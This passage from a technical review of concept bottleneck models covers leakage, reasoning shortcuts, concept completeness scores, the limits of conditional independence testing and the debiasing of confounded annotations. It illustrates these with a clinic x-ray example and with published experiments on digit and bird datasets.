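With a deterministic encoder there is no randomness to average over, so Λ equals I(Ĉ;Y). With a random encoder, Λ can lie strictly between the limits. For example, let S be a fair bit, let Y = S, and let the encoder output S but flip it 10% of the time. A single output carries 0.53 bits about Y. But the model averages over the encoder's possible outputs, so it can give the correct label a probability of 0.9 every time. The leakage is then 1 + log₂ 0.9, or about 0.85 bits, below the upper limit of 1 bit. It exceeds 0.53 bits because the average works like a soft concept, which carries more information than one random draw.

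If separation holds, leakage is zero. Under the intervention G is independent of S, so

$$p(\hat c\mid s)=\sum_g p(\hat c\mid g)\,p(g)=p(\hat c)$$

The averaged prediction q̄(y|s) is then the same for every s, so it doesn't depend on the image. No such prediction can score above −H(Y), so Λ ≤ 0. Since I(Ĉ;Y) can't be negative, Λ = 0.

This result bears on a disagreement about why leakage occurs. Havasi and colleagues attribute it to soft concepts, using the example of telling cats from dogs by fur and tail, while Marconato and colleagues attribute it to a lack of separation. The two explanations are compatible. Soft values make leakage easier but aren't necessary for it, since the encoder that outputs "spur" for either a spur or a screw leaks through one hard bit.

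### Zero leakage without separation

The converse, that zero leakage implies separation, would be useful because leakage is easier to measure. One test with one label would then be enough to establish separation. Marconato and colleagues argue for something close to this in the preprint. They apply the data-processing inequality to their lower bound and obtain I(Ĉ;Y) ≥ I(Ĉ;S). Leakage could then be zero only if the learned concepts contained no information about S.

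The inequality runs the other way. Y depends on the rest of the system only through S, so processing S into Y can only lose information:

$$I(\hat C;Y)\ \le\ I(\hat C;S)$$

For a counterexample, let S be two independent fair bits, such as whether there is a screw and whether the x-ray shows a left knee. Y is the first bit, and the encoder's output reveals only the second. Then I(Ĉ;S) is one bit, while I(Ĉ;Y) and Λ are both zero. The encoder responds to something outside the concepts, and a test based on screws would never detect it. The version published in the journal *Entropy* in November 2023 repeats the reversed inequality. The two bounds and the proof that separation gives zero leakage still hold because they don't rely on it.

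The converse still fails if we require zero leakage for every possible label based on S, as the earlier example of two fair coins shows. If G and S are the coins and the encoder reports whether they differ, no label based on S leaks. But with G fixed, changing S always flips the output, which violates separation. Containing "no information about S" is therefore not equivalent to separation, although Marconato and colleagues treat the two as equivalent. The quantity to check is I(Ĉ;S|G), which is one bit here. It is zero exactly when separation holds, provided the data include every combination of G and S.

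A low leakage score is therefore evidence about the tested label, but the encoder could still rely heavily on some other feature. The practical scores discussed later have the same limit.

### Shapes that give away their position

*GlanceNets*, an earlier paper by Marconato, Passerini and Teso, reports the clearest experiment on separation. It uses dSprites, a set of 737,280 artificial black-and-white images that each show one small figure. The images cover every combination of three shapes, six sizes, 40 rotations and a 32 × 32 grid of positions, so the experimenters knew and controlled every factor.

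They trained encoders with full annotations for shape, size and rotation, on images where the figure was always near the centre. They then moved the figure around the frame and tested whether a classifier could tell from the learned concepts alone whether it was near one corner. None of the three concepts depends on position, so with an encoder that satisfied separation, the classifier would have done no better than chance.

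Marconato and colleagues score leakage from 0% (guessing) to 100% (perfect prediction). The concept bottleneck model scored 80%, which corresponds to 90% accuracy if they calculated it as in their companion experiment on digits. So complete and correct annotations don't guarantee separation. Every figure in the training images was at the centre, so training never penalised the encoder for letting position affect its estimates of shape, size and rotation elsewhere.

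GlanceNet, the model the paper proposes, also learns to reconstruct the image from its internal values, a technique that encourages disentanglement. In tests where all the factors varied during training, it was better aligned than the bottleneck model in 13 of 15 comparisons. This didn't help on the position task, where GlanceNet without its final component leaked 98%, more than the plain bottleneck.

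The final component, a filter for unfamiliar images, rejects an image if its learned values lie far from those of every training class or if its reconstruction is poor. The thresholds are set so that about 95% of the training images pass, and the model outputs a random label for any image that is rejected. Leakage was negligible with the filter, but plots of the learned values show that the two classes of position are still separable. The filter stopped the model from using the information without removing it from the concepts, so the experiment supports rejecting unfamiliar images more than it supports disentanglement as a cure for leakage. Such a filter also would not help in the clinic, where x-rays with screws are familiar.

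### Right answers from wrong concepts

An encoder can respond only to the named factors and still get the concepts wrong. The main evidence comes from neuro-symbolic models, in which the label predictor applies a logical rule that people wrote in advance. These models usually train on labels without concept annotations, on the theory that a correct rule will force the encoder to learn the right concepts.

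Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give the example of a self-driving car with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". An encoder that reports a red light whenever either one is present makes the car stop at all the right times. But suppose the same encoder is used in an emergency vehicle, which may go through a red light if no pedestrian is in the way. When there is a pedestrian, the encoder reports a red light and no pedestrian, and the vehicle drives on. Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut, meaning that the model predicts labels correctly from concepts that don't mean what the rule's author intended. Label accuracy under the original rule can't reveal the problem, because the wrong concepts give the same labels as the right ones.

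*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) gives a cleaner case, using two handwritten digits. The label is whether their sum is odd, and the model has to read the digits and apply that rule. Suppose it reads every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1. Shown a 7 and a 4, it computes 1 + 0 = 1 and answers "odd", which is correct because the true sum is 11. The model misreads eight of the ten digits but gives the right answer for every pair, because the parity of a sum depends only on the parities of its parts.

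This encoder satisfies separation because handwriting does not affect its readings. It also meets condition D1, because each reading depends on one digit. It fails only D2, because the readings alternate between 0 and 1 as the digit rises from 0 to 9. Another wrong encoder meets D2 as well. It reads each digit g as 9 − g, so 7 becomes 2 and 4 becomes 5. The sum of its readings is always 18 minus the true sum, which has the same parity. This encoder is perfectly aligned and gives perfect labels even though it misreads every digit.

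There are many such encoders. If the model reads both images in the same way, it gets every label right as long as it preserves the parity of all ten digits or reverses the parity of all ten. In either case, each digit has five acceptable readings, so 2 × 5¹⁰, or about 19.5 million, ways of reading the digits get every label right, and only one of them identifies every digit correctly.

In Bortolotti and colleagues' experiments, a model given the correct parity rule had an F1 score of 0.99 on the labels but 0.43 on the concepts. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines a classifier's precision with the share of relevant cases it finds.) A concept bottleneck model trained without concept annotations, which also had to learn the rule, scored 0.90 on the labels and 0.09 on the concepts. On a second task, classifying computer-generated scenes of two to four objects by a logical formula, the bottleneck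 model scored 0.99 on the labels and 0.19 on the concepts. The models also tended to merge many digits into a few values, which suggests that training favours the simplest interpretation of the concepts that still predicts the labels.

Learning the rule makes the problem worse because errors in the encoder and the rule can then cancel out. The label predictor can adapt to any reading of the digits that never gives an odd and an even digit the same value.

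### When the labels determine the concepts

Concepts are identifiable if every model that fits the data perfectly has learned them correctly. When the model learns its own rule and has no concept annotations, the learned concepts have no names. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore count a solution as correct if reordering its concepts and renaming their values one for one recovers the true concepts, provided the learned rule makes up for these changes. Reading the digit g as 9 − g would then be acceptable, but it is a shortcut when the rule is fixed and expects the real digits.

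Their theorem has three assumptions:

1. The image determines the true concepts, so a good enough encoder could always recover them.
2. The true concepts determine the label.
3. If two sets of concept values lead to different labels, a model that hesitates between them can't be more confident in any label than it would be with one of the two sets alone.

Under these assumptions, shortcuts that involve randomness can't exist without deterministic ones, in which each combination of true concepts always leads to the same learned values. It is therefore enough to count the deterministic shortcuts. If there are none, every model that reaches the maximum likelihood has learned the intended concepts and the intended rule.

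The second assumption implies that the concepts screen off the label, so the parity example shows that even a complete concept set doesn't guarantee that what a model learns has the intended meaning. Real data often violate the first two assumptions. For example, a branch can hide a bird's wings, and two radiologists may grade similar knees differently. The third is a property of the label predictor, and Bortolotti and colleagues show that it holds for several popular designs but not all. The theorem also assumes that the model fits the data perfectly, which real training only approximates.

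Predicting the sum of two digits, unlike predicting its parity, has no shortcuts. When the rule is fixed, a model that processes both images in the same way must assign two 7s the same value, and because they add up to 14, that value must be 7. The same argument works for every digit. In the experiment, the bottleneck model without annotations scored 0.98 on the labels and 0.99 on the concepts, and learned the rule perfectly.

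The result depends on the training set as well as the task. Andolfi and Giunchiglia point out that if the only training pairs are (0, 6) and (2, 8), a model can label them as (3, 3) and (5, 5) and get both sums right. According to Marconato and colleagues, whether a model can avoid shortcuts depends on the rule, the coverage of the training data, the set of functions the network can learn, and the loss function. One way to restrict that set of functions is to use an encoder that predicts each concept separately.

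Bortolotti and colleagues tested the effect of coverage on the parity task. They trained a bottleneck model on pairs of digits that were both odd, both even, or odd then even, and tested it on the remaining case, even then odd. They also varied whether the model received annotations for the digits and direct training on the rule.

| Extra supervision | Label F1, familiar pairs | Label F1, even digit then odd |
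|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Rule only | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Digits only | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Digits and rule | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Without supervision, the model was almost always wrong on the new pairs. A shortcut that subtracts one parity from the other would fail this way, because it separates the training cases but goes wrong when the even digit comes first. Even with every digit annotated, the model could still learn a rule that failed on unseen combinations. The usual annotated bottleneck corresponds to the "digits only" row.

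Bortolotti and colleagues tried three less demanding remedies: making the model reconstruct the image, spreading its predictions evenly over the concept values, and training it to give the same reading to altered copies of an image. Only the last helped noticeably, and although the model merged fewer digits, it didn't identify them any better.

### One label for each concept

Andolfi and Giunchiglia had more success with a few annotations. Their model maps each image to a point in an abstract space and represents each concept by a prototype, the average position of its labelled examples. It identifies the concepts in a new image from the nearest prototypes. When the model learns from an image without concept labels, the update depends both on how badly the prediction breaks the rule and on how close the image lies to each prototype, whereas in an ordinary network it would depend only on the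 rule.

Giving an existing neuro-symbolic model one labelled example per concept raised its concept F1 score from 4% to 96% on a digit task and from 25% to 94% on another synthetic task. In both tasks the model had the correct rule from the start, so the results don't apply directly to a bottleneck that has to learn its rule.

Their analysis assumes, roughly, that all images of the same concept lie nearest to the same prototype, whatever their style. This is a form of content-style separation. It doesn't ensure that the prototype has the right name, which comes from the labelled example. But once one handwritten 7 is labelled, the same name applies to all the others because they share a prototype, which is why so few labels are enough.

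The assumption is reasonable for digits, which look different from one another in almost any handwriting, but much less safe for clinical images. If the single x-ray labelled "spur" also shows a screw, the prototype may represent either the spur or the screw, and an encoder that groups knees by their screws will apply the label to patients who have a screw but no spur.

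## Measuring whether a concept set is complete

Screening off is a property of the data, so one can check it by measuring I(Y;X|C), without a concept bottleneck model. In the clinic example, this took one line of arithmetic because only spurs and screws mattered. With real images, nobody can list the possible values of X, so researchers either train networks to estimate I(Y;X|C) or test whether it is zero.

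### The completeness score

Havasi and colleagues take the information that the concepts carry about the label and divide it by the information in the concepts and the image together:

$$\text{completeness}=\frac{I(Y;C)}{I(Y;C,X)}$$

The denominator equals I(Y;C) + I(Y;X|C). The score is therefore 1 exactly when the label is independent of X given the concepts, and 0 when the concepts carry no information about the label.

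In the clinic that refers anyone with a spur or a screw, the two features agree in 90% of patients. The clinic refers 55% of patients, so the label has an entropy of 0.993 bits, and the x-ray fully determines it. Knowing only whether a patient has a spur leaves 0.234 bits of uncertainty. The spur concept therefore supplies 0.758 of the 0.993 bits, for a score of about 0.76. If screws were as common as spurs but independent of them, the score would fall to 0.38.

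Because the score is a proportion, the same score can correspond to very different amounts of missing information. A score of 0.95 would leave 0.05 bits missing in the clinic example. For 200 equally common bird species, it would leave 0.38 bits missing, if the photograph and the concepts together identify the species. The missing bits are therefore worth reporting alongside the score.

To estimate the score, Havasi and colleagues train a hard bottleneck model with some extra binary concepts, z, that have no names. The network learns them from the image, choosing whatever helps to predict the label (the model can also use them as a side channel to improve its predictions). A small additional network learns to guess z from the annotated concepts. This gives two ways to predict the label:

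$$q(y\mid c)=\sum_z p(z\mid c)\,p(y\mid c,z),\qquad q(y\mid c,x)=\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid c,z)$$

Both use the true concepts, but only q(y|c,x) has access to the image. The estimate is

$$\frac{H(Y)+\mathbb{E}[\log_2 q(y\mid c)]}{H(Y)+\mathbb{E}[\log_2 q(y\mid c,x)]}$$

If z learns to detect screws in the clinic, q(y|c,x) is always right and the estimate is 0.76, the correct value. If z learns nothing useful, the two predictions are identical and the estimate is 1, even though 0.23 bits are missing. The estimate can also be too low if the small network predicts z poorly. Havasi and colleagues used 20 unnamed concepts on one dataset and 100 on another, and found that adding more did not significantly improve prediction. Stopping there is sensible, but the concepts may still be missing information that this kind of network fails to find.

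### Adding concepts group by group

Havasi and colleagues tried the score on the CUB birds and on hospital records from MIMIC-III, a public database. The hospital records cover 17,289 patients at 796,250 points in time. The hospital task is to predict an early warning score from 0 to 15, which alerts staff to abnormal vital signs. Each abnormality adds points, such as one for a mild fever and three for severely low blood pressure. The 22 concepts are these abnormalities, in five groups for blood pressure, temperature, breathing rate, heart rate and oxygen saturation.

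On both datasets, Havasi and colleagues found that the completeness score rose as they trained with more groups of concepts, and it eventually reached 1. This final value was expected because the full concept sets are complete by construction. The hospital records had no concept annotations, so the researchers made concepts from the 22 terms that add up to the warning score. The full CUB concept lists identify the species as long as no two species have the same list. Reaching 1 on the full sets therefore only checks the estimator. The partial sets are more informative because they show that the estimate responds when concepts are missing. They don't show that a value such as 0.8 is accurate, because there was no known true value to compare it with.

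On the birds, the score reached 1 before all the concept groups had been added, while the accuracy of predicting species from the true concepts kept rising. Havasi and colleagues attribute this to concepts that the photographs don't show. Suppose two species differ only in belly colour, and every photograph shows the bird from behind. Without a belly concept, the other concepts leave a 50% chance of error. The photograph can't reduce it, so the score is already 1. Adding belly colour raises accuracy to 100% without changing the score. This can easily happen in CUB, whose class-level annotations include parts of the bird that are out of view. The same pattern would appear if the unnamed concepts had missed a visible difference, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

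Adding a concept can lower the score if the concept contains information from outside the image, because knowing it can make the image more informative about Y. For example, a shadow on an x-ray might be informative only once the patient's age is known. When the image determines the concepts, the denominator is I(Y;X) whatever the list contains, so adding a concept can't lower the score.

As with the animal attributes, a complete set did not produce an accurate model. With all 22 hospital concepts, the best model that Havasi and colleagues trained predicted the warning score correctly only 48.5% of the time, because it predicted the concepts poorly. It got all 22 right in only 41% of cases.

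### Comparing two predictors

A simpler check, which needs no unnamed concepts, is to train one predictor of the label on the true concepts and another on the true concepts and the image, then compare their average log loss on new data. Log loss is −log₂ of the probability given to the correct label. If both predictors are as good as possible, their losses are H(Y|C) and H(Y|C,X), and the difference is exactly I(Y;X|C). In the clinic, the losses would be 0.234 and 0 bits.

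Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) developed this method for language models in *Conditional probing*, to measure how much a network's inner layers reveal about a word's part of speech beyond what the word itself reveals. The usual approach had been to train one predictor on the layer and another on the word, then subtract the word's score from the layer's. This can mislead, because a layer that encoded only the unusual cases, where a word is not playing its most common role, would score lower than the word alone. The difference would be negative even though the layer adds information. Giving the word to both predictors fixes this. In the language model ELMo, the change raised the estimate for the second layer from 0.16 to 0.20 bits, close to the first layer's 0.22 bits.

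The same problem arises with concepts. On CUB, a predictor given the correct concept list can beat any image classifier, but this doesn't show whether the image contains useful information that the list lacks. Testing that requires giving the image predictor the concepts as well.

The result also depends on what the predictors can learn. Hewitt and colleagues therefore describe the difference as usable information, relative to a chosen family of predictors. They give the example of an encrypted document, which contains as much information about its topic as the original, though no ordinary classifier will find it. Likewise, if the network shrinks each x-ray until the screws disappear, the image will seem to add nothing. So if the image doesn't reduce the loss, this network found no extra information with this much data, but a better one might.

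A positive result is stronger evidence, but it can also mislead. Suppose the clinic refers patients who have either a spur or a narrowed joint but not both. A linear concept predictor can't represent that rule, but a deep network with access to the x-ray can, and its lower loss will look like evidence of a missing concept. This is easy to avoid with a handful of binary concepts because, given enough data, a table of label frequencies for each combination is the best possible concept predictor.

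Mistakes in the annotations have a similar effect. Suppose half of the clinic's patients have a spur and the clinic refers exactly those patients, but annotators get the spur wrong in 10% of knees, equally often in both directions. An x-ray that shows spurs clearly then adds 0.47 bits of information about the referral beyond the annotations, because it reveals which annotations are wrong. The annotated values fail to screen off the label from the x-ray, but the remedy is better annotation rather than an extra concept.

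### What a formal test can do

Neither method comes with a guarantee about errors, but a statistical test would. It would reject the hypothesis that Y is independent of X given C only when the data would be unlikely if that hypothesis were true. The test's level is its maximum rate of false alarms, usually 5%, and its power is the rate at which it detects a dependence when one exists.

A simple way to test ordinary independence is to shuffle the labels many times and check whether the real data show a stronger relationship than the shuffled data. Testing independence given the concepts requires shuffling labels only among patients with the same concept values. If a concept is continuous, such as joint width in millimetres, no two patients share a value, so no labels can be shuffled.

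No method avoids this problem without further assumptions. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2018) proved that if a test keeps false alarms to 5% for every conditionally independent distribution with a density, it detects any given dependence at most 5% of the time, whatever the sample size. Such a test is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting conditional independence at random 5% of the time.

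*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why these tests fail. C is drawn from a normal distribution, and A and B are each the thirtieth decimal digit of C plus separate random noise. A and B are clearly related, and C seems irrelevant when measured to any realistic precision. But the digit is part of C, so A and B are independent given C, and a test that reported conditional dependence would be wrong. Shah and Peters showed that for every conditionally dependent distribution, there is a conditionally independent one that the test can't distinguish from it, so the test can't reject one without rejecting the other.

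A weaker guarantee is that, for each distribution, the false-alarm rate will come down to 5% with enough data, with no limit on how much is enough. Many familiar tests, including the t-test, have only this guarantee. Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, proved that for any conditional-independence test of this kind, there are dependent distributions that it detects barely more than 5% of the time, however much data it receives. But Sutherland also constructed a useful one, which has some power against every dependence and eventually detects all those above a chosen strength.

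Assumptions can restore more of a test's power. A common one is that the distributions of X and Y change smoothly with C, which rules out the trick with the decimal digit. Shah and Peters propose a test that requires only good predictions. In the clinic example, this means predicting both the referral and the presence of a screw from the concepts, multiplying the two errors for each patient, and averaging the products. If the concepts screen off the screw from the referral, the average should be near zero. When the clinic refers patients for either a spur or a screw, those without a spur have a 10% chance of a screw and the same chance of referral, and their products average 0.09. Patients with a spur are always referred, so their products are zero and the overall average is 0.045.

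This test is valid if the product of the two mean squared prediction errors shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the number of patients. It can miss a dependence that cancels out, for example if screws made referral more likely without a spur and less likely with one. He and colleagues studied a popular family of tests that compare residuals more flexibly, and found that their false alarms come largely from errors in predicting from C. Tuning these tests to detect more dependence also tended to produce more false alarms.

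### Too many combinations of binary concepts

Shah and Peters's theorem requires only the conditioning variable to be continuous, so it doesn't cover binary concepts. For binary concepts, one can divide the data into strata, one for each combination of concept values, and run an ordinary independence test in each. Sutherland proves that, for any discrete conditioning variable, a test of this type can limit false alarms at every sample size and will make only finitely many mistakes as data accumulate.

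The difficulty is the number of strata, which can reach 2^k for k binary concepts. Ten concepts allow 1,024 combinations, so a dataset with as many knees as the OAI study, spread evenly, would have about 36 in each. The 112 bird concepts allow about 5 × 10³³ combinations, but there are only 11,788 photographs. Kim, Neykov and colleagues (2021) proved in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* that the problem is hard because values of the conditioning variable rarely repeat, whether it is discrete or continuous. If almost every patient has a unique combination of concepts, a test that is valid for all discrete distributions has almost no power.

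Canonne, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2017), in *Testing Conditional Independence of Discrete Distributions*, worked out how much data is needed when the label and the feature under test are both binary. To detect a dependence of fixed size, the sample must grow roughly as the number of strata to the power 6/7. This is slower than linear growth because the test can pool weak evidence from every stratum that contains at least four cases. Still, ten more binary concepts multiply the required sample by about 380 in the worst case. This result also covers only one binary feature that someone has already thought to test, such as the presence of a screw, whereas a whole image has vastly more possible values.

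Real concepts rarely occur in every possible combination. A fever can't be both mild and severe, and the CUB birds have at most 200 distinct concept lists. But when each list belongs to one species, the label never varies among examples with the same list, so there is nothing to test.

When a network computes concepts as real-valued scores, those scores are functions of the image, so their completeness depends on whether the computation discards anything relevant to the label. Sutherland extends the impossibility result to one such case, in which the computation keeps some of the input's coordinates and drops the rest. The result can't hold for every computation, because scores that allow exact reconstruction of the image screen off the label from the image, whatever the scores are called. A long list of precise scores may therefore be complete without describing anything a person would recognise.

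### Concept sets outside the standard benchmarks

Researchers rarely know whether a realistic concept set is complete. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) surveyed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models and found that 72 used CUB. They judged that six of the ten most common datasets have noisy concept annotations and five lack some concept values. They also note that it is unclear whether these concept sets are complete, since nobody designed the datasets for this purpose.

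They therefore built a dataset for which they knew the answer. It contains images of two types of fictional robot, and a known rule gives the probability of each type from body features such as foot shape. Feet come in ten varieties, five pointed and five flat, but the rule uses only whether they are pointed or flat. One model had the rule's seven concepts. Another had the concepts that annotators might list after seeing a limited sample, with a separate concept for each of the six foot varieties in the training data.

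An ordinary network was 88% accurate. The bottleneck model with the rule's concepts reached 84.5% without corrections and 92% with every concept corrected. The model with the annotators' concepts reached only 85.7% after the same corrections. The shortfall came from the 40% of test robots with an unfamiliar variety of feet. All six foot concepts are false for these robots, so the concepts don't show whether the feet are pointed or flat. After corrections, the model with the annotators' concepts classified 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others.

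In the training data, the six foot concepts are always enough to tell whether a robot's feet are pointed, so a completeness score computed on that data would have shown no gap. The gap appeared only when the population changed, so a score from one hospital may not hold at another.

As Espinosa Zarlenga removed more bird concepts, label accuracy fell most in models that restrict leakage, such as the independent bottleneck. The drop doesn't measure how incomplete a typical concept set is, because the experimenter chose which concepts to remove.

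Many recent models avoid human annotation. A language model lists concepts that might distinguish the classes, and a vision-language model, trained on images and text together, estimates which ones each image shows. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) warns that such lists may lack the information needed for the task. The lists sometimes include concepts that no photograph can show, such as "spicy" or "loud".

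Skirzyński and colleagues tested this approach on the robots. The standard bottleneck was 72.7% accurate with concepts from a language model and 74.2% accurate with single words ranked by the vision-language model CLIP. Both were well below the 84.5% that the rule's own concepts allowed. Part of the gap comes from labelling. For a list of concepts that human annotators might have drawn up, accuracy fell from 77.6% to 71.9% when CLIP did the labelling. Replacing CLIP's scores for the machine-written concepts with the true values doesn't isolate the effect of the missing concepts, because the label predictors had learned from those scores and became less accurate after the change.

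Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, studied annotation separately from the choice of concepts by giving three kinds of machine-annotated model the concept lists that experts had written for three datasets. The machine annotations could still differ markedly from the experts' own. Models often predicted labels correctly from poor concepts, and label accuracy was not strongly related to concept quality.

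Incorrect annotations can get a higher completeness score than correct ones. Suppose a vision-language model annotates the clinic's x-rays and marks "spur" whenever it detects a spur or a screw. Those annotations match the referrals perfectly and score 1, while correct annotations of the same concept score 0.76.

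## Non-concept features correlated with the concepts

Human annotators can make systematic mistakes too. Suppose a bright streak of glare crosses some of the clinic's x-rays, for reasons unrelated to the patient, and annotators mistake it for a bone spur. An encoder trained on their annotations will match them better if it also responds to glare. This problem comes from the annotations, unlike that of an encoder that detects screws because they often accompany spurs, or one that infers a spur from a narrowed joint.

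| Type of correlation | Graph | Clinic example | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded annotations | x ← u → c | Glare (u) affects the x-ray and makes annotators mark a spur | Correct annotation, and with it content-style separation and screening off |
| Shortcut feature | c ← a → s, with c → y | Old injuries (a) lead to both spurs and screws (s), and the clinic refers patients with spurs | Content-style separation |
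| Correlated concepts | c₁ ← a → c₂ | Age (a) leads to both spurs and narrowed joints | Disentanglement |

To see the effect of confounded annotations, suppose 500 of 1,000 knees have a spur and the clinic refers exactly those patients. Glare affects 20% of x-rays both with and without a spur. Annotators mistake it for a spur, so they mark 600 spurs, 100 of them wrongly. An encoder can match every annotation only by reporting a spur on those 100 x-rays, which violates separation. Screening off also fails, because the x-ray shows which annotations are wrong. One in six marked spurs is false, so the entropy of referral among marked knees is 0.65 bits, and I(Y;X|C) is 0.6 × 0.65, or about 0.39 bits.

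A shortcut feature does not make the annotations wrong, and screening off still holds if the clinic refers patients only for spurs. But training may favour an encoder that detects screws.

Correlated concepts break neither assumption, but an encoder that infers bone spurs from joint width is not disentangled. Correlation also affects explanations of trained networks. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) describes how correlated concepts produce overlapping concept directions, and proposes making those directions orthogonal. Some overlap in information is legitimate, so Parisini and colleagues count as leakage only the information that learned concepts contain about one another beyond what the annotated concepts contain.

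### Removing a confounder with class averages

Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, proposed a repair for confounded annotations. They assume that the label comes first, then the concepts, then the image. Their graph separates the annotated concepts c from the unconfounded concepts d, and adds a hidden confounder u that affects both the annotations and the image:

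$$d=f_1(y)+\varepsilon_d$$
$$c=d+h(u)$$
$$x=f_2(u,d)+f_3(y)+\varepsilon_x$$

The ε terms are noise. The term f₃(y) lets the label affect the image without going through the concepts, so the concept set does not have to be complete. Bahadori and Heckerman assume that u and ε_d are independent of y.

An encoder fitted to c will learn part of h(u), because u also affects the image. To avoid this, Bahadori and Heckerman borrow a technique from econometrics, the instrumental variable, which is a quantity that is related to the variable of interest but independent of the confounder. One first predicts the variable from the instrument, then uses the prediction in place of the original. Here the label is the instrument. Averaging the annotations for each label gives

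$$\mathbb{E}[c\mid y]=f_1(y)+\mathbb{E}[h(u)]+\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_d]$$

The last two terms don't depend on y, so any difference between two labels' averages comes from f₁(y). In the glare example, the average annotation is 1 for referred patients and 0.2 for the others. Training an encoder on these averages doesn't reward it for responding to glare, because the target for a knee without a spur is 0.2 whether or not there is glare.

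The full algorithm has four steps:

1. Estimate d̂(y) = E[c|y]. With categories such as bird species, this is the average annotation in each class.
2. Train a network to predict a distribution over d̂ from the image.
3. Train the label predictor on concept values drawn from that distribution, so that it takes the encoder's uncertainty into account.
4. Subtract each concept's average over the dataset from its predicted value, which removes the constants, and rank the concepts by the result.

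Training a further network on the errors left after step 3 gives an estimate of how incomplete the concepts are.

As evidence of confounding, Bahadori and Heckerman predicted CUB's 312 original concepts both from the photograph and from the species average. They used the annotators' certainty to score each annotation from 0 (definitely absent) to 1 (definitely present), with 0.5 for parts that were not visible. For 112 concepts, the predictions from photographs correlated more strongly with these scores than the species averages did. (The standard CUB list also has 112 concepts, by coincidence.) The ten concepts with the largest gaps all described colours, such as a green back or a pink upper tail.

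This could happen because the lighting or background misled the annotators, but it could also happen without any mistakes. Males and females of a species can differ in colour, and a photograph may show the bird's sex. It also shows whether the bird's back is in view, which helps to predict a score of 0.5. The structural equations attribute every departure from the species average to the confounder or to noise, so the method removes real variation within a species along with the annotators' mistakes.

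Bahadori and Heckerman first tested the method on synthetic data, with 100-dimensional labels and confounders that they drew independently and combined linearly. Ordinary training never fully recovered the true concepts, however large the sample, because more data can't correct a systematic error in the annotations. The debiased estimates were closer to the true concepts. With enough data, they became exact if the confounder and the label affected separate directions of the concept and input spaces, since the encoder could then separate the two effects. The synthetic data satisfied the method's assumptions by design, so these results don't show that real data satisfy them.

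On the birds, debiasing raised top-5 accuracy (the share of photographs for which the correct species is among the model's five best guesses) from 39.5% to 49.3%. Bahadori and Heckerman also ran a remove-and-retrain test, in which they set the lowest-ranked concepts to zero, retrained the label predictor, and repeated this with larger shares of the concepts, up to 95%. Relative to its starting accuracy, the debiased model stayed above the ordinary one throughout, so its ranking was better at identifying the concepts that help to predict species. The test doesn't show which parts of the photograph the encoder uses to predict the concepts.

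### What the averages keep and lose

One of Bahadori and Heckerman's own examples raises doubts about the premise that u is independent of y. An annotator marked a Pelagic Cormorant as definitely having a green back, apparently because of the photograph's colour and the reflections in it. The species average was only 0.12, and the debiased model predicted 0.11, which looks like a successful correction. But seabirds probably appear over water more often than crows do. If the confounder depends on the species, the average becomes

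$$\mathbb{E}[c\mid y]=f_1(y)+\mathbb{E}[h(u)\mid y]+\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_d]$$

and the middle term is no longer constant. Suppose neither of two species has a green back, but annotators mark one whenever they see green reflections, which appear in 40% of photographs of one species and 10% of the other. The averages are 0.4 and 0.1, and the entire difference comes from the reflections. More photographs would only measure it more precisely. The premise therefore excludes a confounder that is itself a shortcut to the label, which is when a model gains most by using it.

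Averaging correct annotations doesn't remove a shortcut feature from a model either. If the clinic refers exactly the patients with spurs, the average annotation is 1 for referred patients and 0 for everyone else. These averages equal the original annotations, so an encoder that detects screws is as accurate as before.

Even when the premise holds, training on the averages encourages the encoder to use any clue to the label y in the image, because each concept's new target is a function of y. These clues include the f₃(y) term, which could represent a bird's habitat. An encoder could recognise the species from its habitat and output that species' average concept values.

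The loss of detail is greatest when there are few classes. Suppose a clinic refers anyone with a spur or a narrowed joint, each of which independently affects half the patients. Two-thirds of referred patients have a spur and two-thirds have a narrowed joint. After averaging, every referred patient has a value of 0.67 for both concepts, and everyone else has 0 for both. The targets for the two concepts are identical, so an explanation can't show which one led to the referral.

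The standard CUB labels come from almost the same procedure, since Koh and colleagues' majority vote amounts to rounding each species average to 0 or 1. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* reports that these labels agree with the per-image annotations on about 82% of image–concept pairs. Agreement rises only to about 84% among the annotators' most certain answers, so hesitant guesses are not the main cause of the disagreement. Sometimes the annotator was wrong, but in other cases the class-level label describes a part of the bird that is out of view or a colour that the bird lacks. Koh and colleagues' encoders agreed with the class-level labels about 97% of the time, which would be hard to achieve without predicting what is typical of the species.

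### Saliency maps and masked birds

Researchers had suspected this since 2021, when *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* used saliency maps, which are heat maps of pixel importance, to examine encoders that had predicted the concepts correctly. The important pixels covered the whole bird for "wing pattern" and missed the legs for "leg colour". This happened with both joint and independent training, so training the encoder without feedback from label prediction errors didn't prevent it.

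*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found a similar pattern with another saliency technique. The bird's eye was often important whatever the concept, and concepts with similar predicted values, such as brown upperparts and a striped breast, often had similar maps. Exceptions were rare but included one map for a dagger-shaped bill that matched the bill.

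Saliency maps alone are weak evidence, and the 2021 paper acknowledges that existing methods may be unsuitable for concept bottlenecks. Altering the image is a more direct test. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, edited the bill out of a bird photograph, and their model still confidently predicted the bill's colour, length and shape. For two of these concepts, its predictions remained confident after they removed the whole head.

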